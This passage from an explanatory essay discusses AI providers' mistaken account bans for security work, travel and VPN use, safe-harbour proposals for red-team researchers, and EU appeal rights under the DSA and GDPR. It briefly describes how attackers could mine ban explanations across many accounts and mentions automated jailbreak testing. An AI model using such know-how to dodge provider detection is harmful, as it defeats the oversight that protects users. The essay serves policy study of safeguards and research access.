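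The evidence for the reinstatement is the screenshot described in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the email, OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account but mentioned neither reverse engineering nor a change of policy. If the email is genuine, OpenAI admitted that the ban was wrong, but the researcher's account of what caused it is still an inference, though a reasonable one given the label "cyber abuse" and the engineer's statement.

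Other users complained too. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking user who reported losing a four-year-old account on 12 October after similar work, and a developer who received a warning in November after a security review of their own code. OpenAI had not said how many accounts the problem affected. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported that it refused individual requests, but they did not report bans.

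The filters' difficulty with dual-use work explains the restrictions more simply than Koebler's view that large companies are protecting one another from customers who want control over their own devices. Taking apart a compiled program is a normal step both in repairing an abandoned gadget and in attacking one. Gogineni's statement is also more consistent with a badly placed boundary between allowed and blocked work than with a policy of protecting manufacturers.

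### When a whole organisation loses access

A mistaken ban on an organisation affects people who never sent the suspicious request. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that OpenAI had deactivated an organisation's account over a safety violation. The user had been moving the organisation's own servers and had asked Codex to write the commands. The user suspected that these commands had looked like an attack, but OpenAI did not confirm this in the thread. The explanation is plausible because administrators and intruders both copy data, change permissions and open connections between machines.

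OpenAI has confirmed that it suspended the toymaker FoloToy in November 2025, after researchers found that the company's AI teddy bear gave children dangerous answers. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the company soon regained access. OpenAI had a good reason for the suspension, but the case still shows how much a product can depend on one account, because the toy used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

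People inside a suspended organisation need a way to object that doesn't depend on its administrator, who may be the person under suspicion. If Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing see this when they log in and can request a review themselves. Their work is still held up in the meantime, however, and a company whose product runs on the model may lose customers within hours.

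### Who bears the errors

Ordinary work often resembles abuse when a reviewer can't see the context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity the company sees in a "gray zone", which includes tasks such as translation, code changes and website building. Mistakes in this zone affect some users more than others.

People in security work are the most exposed to mistaken bans, including some who never work with exploits themselves. A recruiter wrote in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* that OpenAI had closed their account after they pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them for security jobs. The CVs mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard reply, which the recruiter took as a sign that no human had read the appeal. A standard reply doesn't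 prove that, but it gives an innocent user no specific accusation to answer.

In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a development team reported a similar rejection after OpenAI closed its account in June 2026. The team said it had been scanning its own app for vulnerabilities. These reports are one-sided, and someone who had attacked another company's server could write the same post. Still, a provider that encourages developers to test their code should expect many of them to scan their own apps for vulnerabilities.

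Biologists face the same difficulty and have fewer ways to resolve it, because OpenAI grants them vetted access only through approved organisations. There is less public evidence of mistaken bans in biology, perhaps because fewer occur or because biologists are less likely than programmers to complain on a developer forum.

Travellers and users of virtual private networks (VPNs) can trigger the regional rules by mistake. A VPN routes a person's traffic through another computer, which can make them seem to be somewhere else. Someone who lives in a supported country may therefore appear to open an account from an unsupported one because of a badly chosen VPN server, or because of an airport network. Changing places and devices can also look like account sharing. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, one user blamed a suspension on remote work across several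 machines. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not told the user the cause, but stolen and resold accounts do show that pattern. People on a university or company network can be linked to a stranger's banned account because they share an IP address.

The harm also depends on what a user can recover. Anthropic lets banned users log in to delete their account and export their data, though it may restrict the export for some violations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) covers unverified reports of a wave of OpenAI account closures on 7 November, after which some people said they could no longer reach saved chats. Letting a harmless customer export old documents rarely helps an attacker, so providers have little reason to destroy those documents when they ban an account.

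Users who can run AI models on their own machines may switch to doing so, and a provider can't monitor what they do there. VPNLab.io quotes Matt Brown, a penetration tester who is buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning". He used an openly available model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

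Departures like his can make a detector look better. If there are ten professionals for every prober among the accounts with many flags, 9% of those accounts are probing. If half the professionals leave in frustration, the figure rises to 17%, although the detector has not improved. A provider that tracks only how often its bans are correct could mistake the loss of its security customers for an improvement in the detector.

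### Unpaid researchers and safe harbour

Safety researchers who test filters without an invitation are in a worse position than the recruiter because they really are probing, so an accurate detector will find them. They may be studying whether a filter works in other languages or whether a company's claims are true.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety research, because researchers fear being sued or losing their accounts. It proposes that companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action by the company, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. It does not consider the companies' own access programmes an adequate substitute, partly because they are not independent of the companies.

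The technical part matters more for account-level detection. A company that promises not to sue can still close the account halfway through a study, and the researcher may then be unable to finish or repeat the tests.

Companies have since opened more channels for outside findings. Anthropic runs private bounty programmes and gives users an email address for reporting jailbreaks. These channels help researchers who have already found something, but emailing a report does not guarantee that the sender's account will stay open, and a private programme protects only the people the company admits. OpenAI's vetted cybersecurity access covers security work done with the model, not attempts to break the model's own safeguards.

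Attackers could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. Providers could check this claim more easily if researchers registered before testing. A researcher could give a name, describe the study, list the test accounts and agree to report any jailbreak within a fixed time. The filters would stay on for those accounts, and the provider would keep its logs.

Registration would still remove the limit that makes long searches difficult. The UK AI Security Institute ran its automated attack on exempt accounts, so a blanket exemption for anyone who fills in a form would be unwise. A provider could allow a registered researcher a few hundred flags and raise the number after a first useful report. That would be enough for many manual studies. Registering with the provider would not satisfy researchers who want to criticise a company without first asking its permission, and Longpre and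 colleagues' concern about independence applies most to them. A university or another outside body could run the registration instead.

### What EU law requires

A banned user's rights depend partly on where the user lives. In the European Union, the relevant laws are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data.

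| Rule | What it gives a banned user | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| DSA rules for hosting services | A statement of reasons | Services that store content at a user's request |
| DSA rules for online platforms | A free complaint procedure and access to out-of-court dispute bodies | Hosting services that also spread users' content to the public |
| DSA rules for very large search engines | No personal right of appeal, but audits and risk assessments of the service | ChatGPT, among others |
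| GDPR limits on automated decisions | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Decisions about people whose data the GDPR protects |

According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, hosting services must tell users about moderation decisions and explain the reasons. Under the Digital Services Act, these decisions include suspending or closing an account because of information the user provided. The explanation must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automation. Online platforms must also accept complaints about these decisions for at least six months, and they may not resolve them by automated means alone.

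These rules fit AI chatbots awkwardly, because lawmakers wrote them for services such as social networks. A chatbot stores conversations, which looks like hosting, but a private conversation doesn't reach the public, so the complaint rules may not cover it. Companies differ on which of their services they treat as covered. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, customised versions called GPTs, the developer forum and the video tool Sora, but does not name Codex or the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered.

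A user who loses an appeal inside the company may have nowhere else to take it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear such disputes under the DSA, accepts cases about suspended accounts, but only from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

The European Commission placed ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine (Fernandez, 2026, *ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine in the EU*). It was the first generative AI service to receive the label, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). The threshold is 45 million users a month in the EU. Search Engine Journal reports OpenAI's count for ChatGPT search as about 159.1 million, while Anthropic says it is well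 below the threshold. The designation brings independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data, which might eventually produce the error rates that the companies don't publish, but it doesn't give banned users a new appeal.

The GDPR applies more widely because it doesn't depend on the type of service. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A freelance programmer who loses her main tool has a stronger case that the effect is significant than someone who used a chatbot for recipes.

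Whether the rule applies depends largely on the word "solely". If OpenAI's staff still judge most violations that can end an account, as the company said they did in 2024, many of its bans may fall outside the rule. Human review would be a weak defence if the reviewer approved hundreds of automated verdicts an hour without reading them. The right belongs to individuals, so a company whose account is shut down can't rely on it for its own losses.

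### How much to explain

Providers have a serious objection to giving detailed reasons: an explanation can teach an attacker what to avoid on the next account. An attacker with fifty accounts could collect fifty explanations. The DSA leaves some room for this concern, because it asks for reasons as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances.

OpenAI's general policy gives the company even more discretion over what it tells users. In *Transparency and content moderation*, the company writes that it "may notify you with details and reasons" after taking action, and that it will reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. For an innocent user, a reason as broad as "cyber abuse" is nearly useless. The recruiter could defend the CVs only after guessing that they were the problem. If that guess was wrong, the appeal did not address the actual reason for the action.

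A provider can ask a user for information without revealing its own. An appeal form could name the week of the flagged activity and ask the user to describe the work they were doing then. A reviewer with the full record could compare the description with the conversations and, if it would resolve the case, ask for a contract or proof of ownership. An attacker would learn which week was flagged but would still have to invent a story that matched every request from that week. This takes more staff time than a standard rejection, but the 42,000 successful appeals in six months suggest that it would be worthwhile.

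Secrecy is a much weaker excuse when the provider's own systems are at fault. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella asked why appeals were failing after a reported bug. Someone who appeared to be OpenAI staff confirmed that a known issue had led to mistaken deactivations and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. If a company can identify the accounts affected by such a bug, it can restore them all without waiting for tickets or revealing anything about its filters to attackers.
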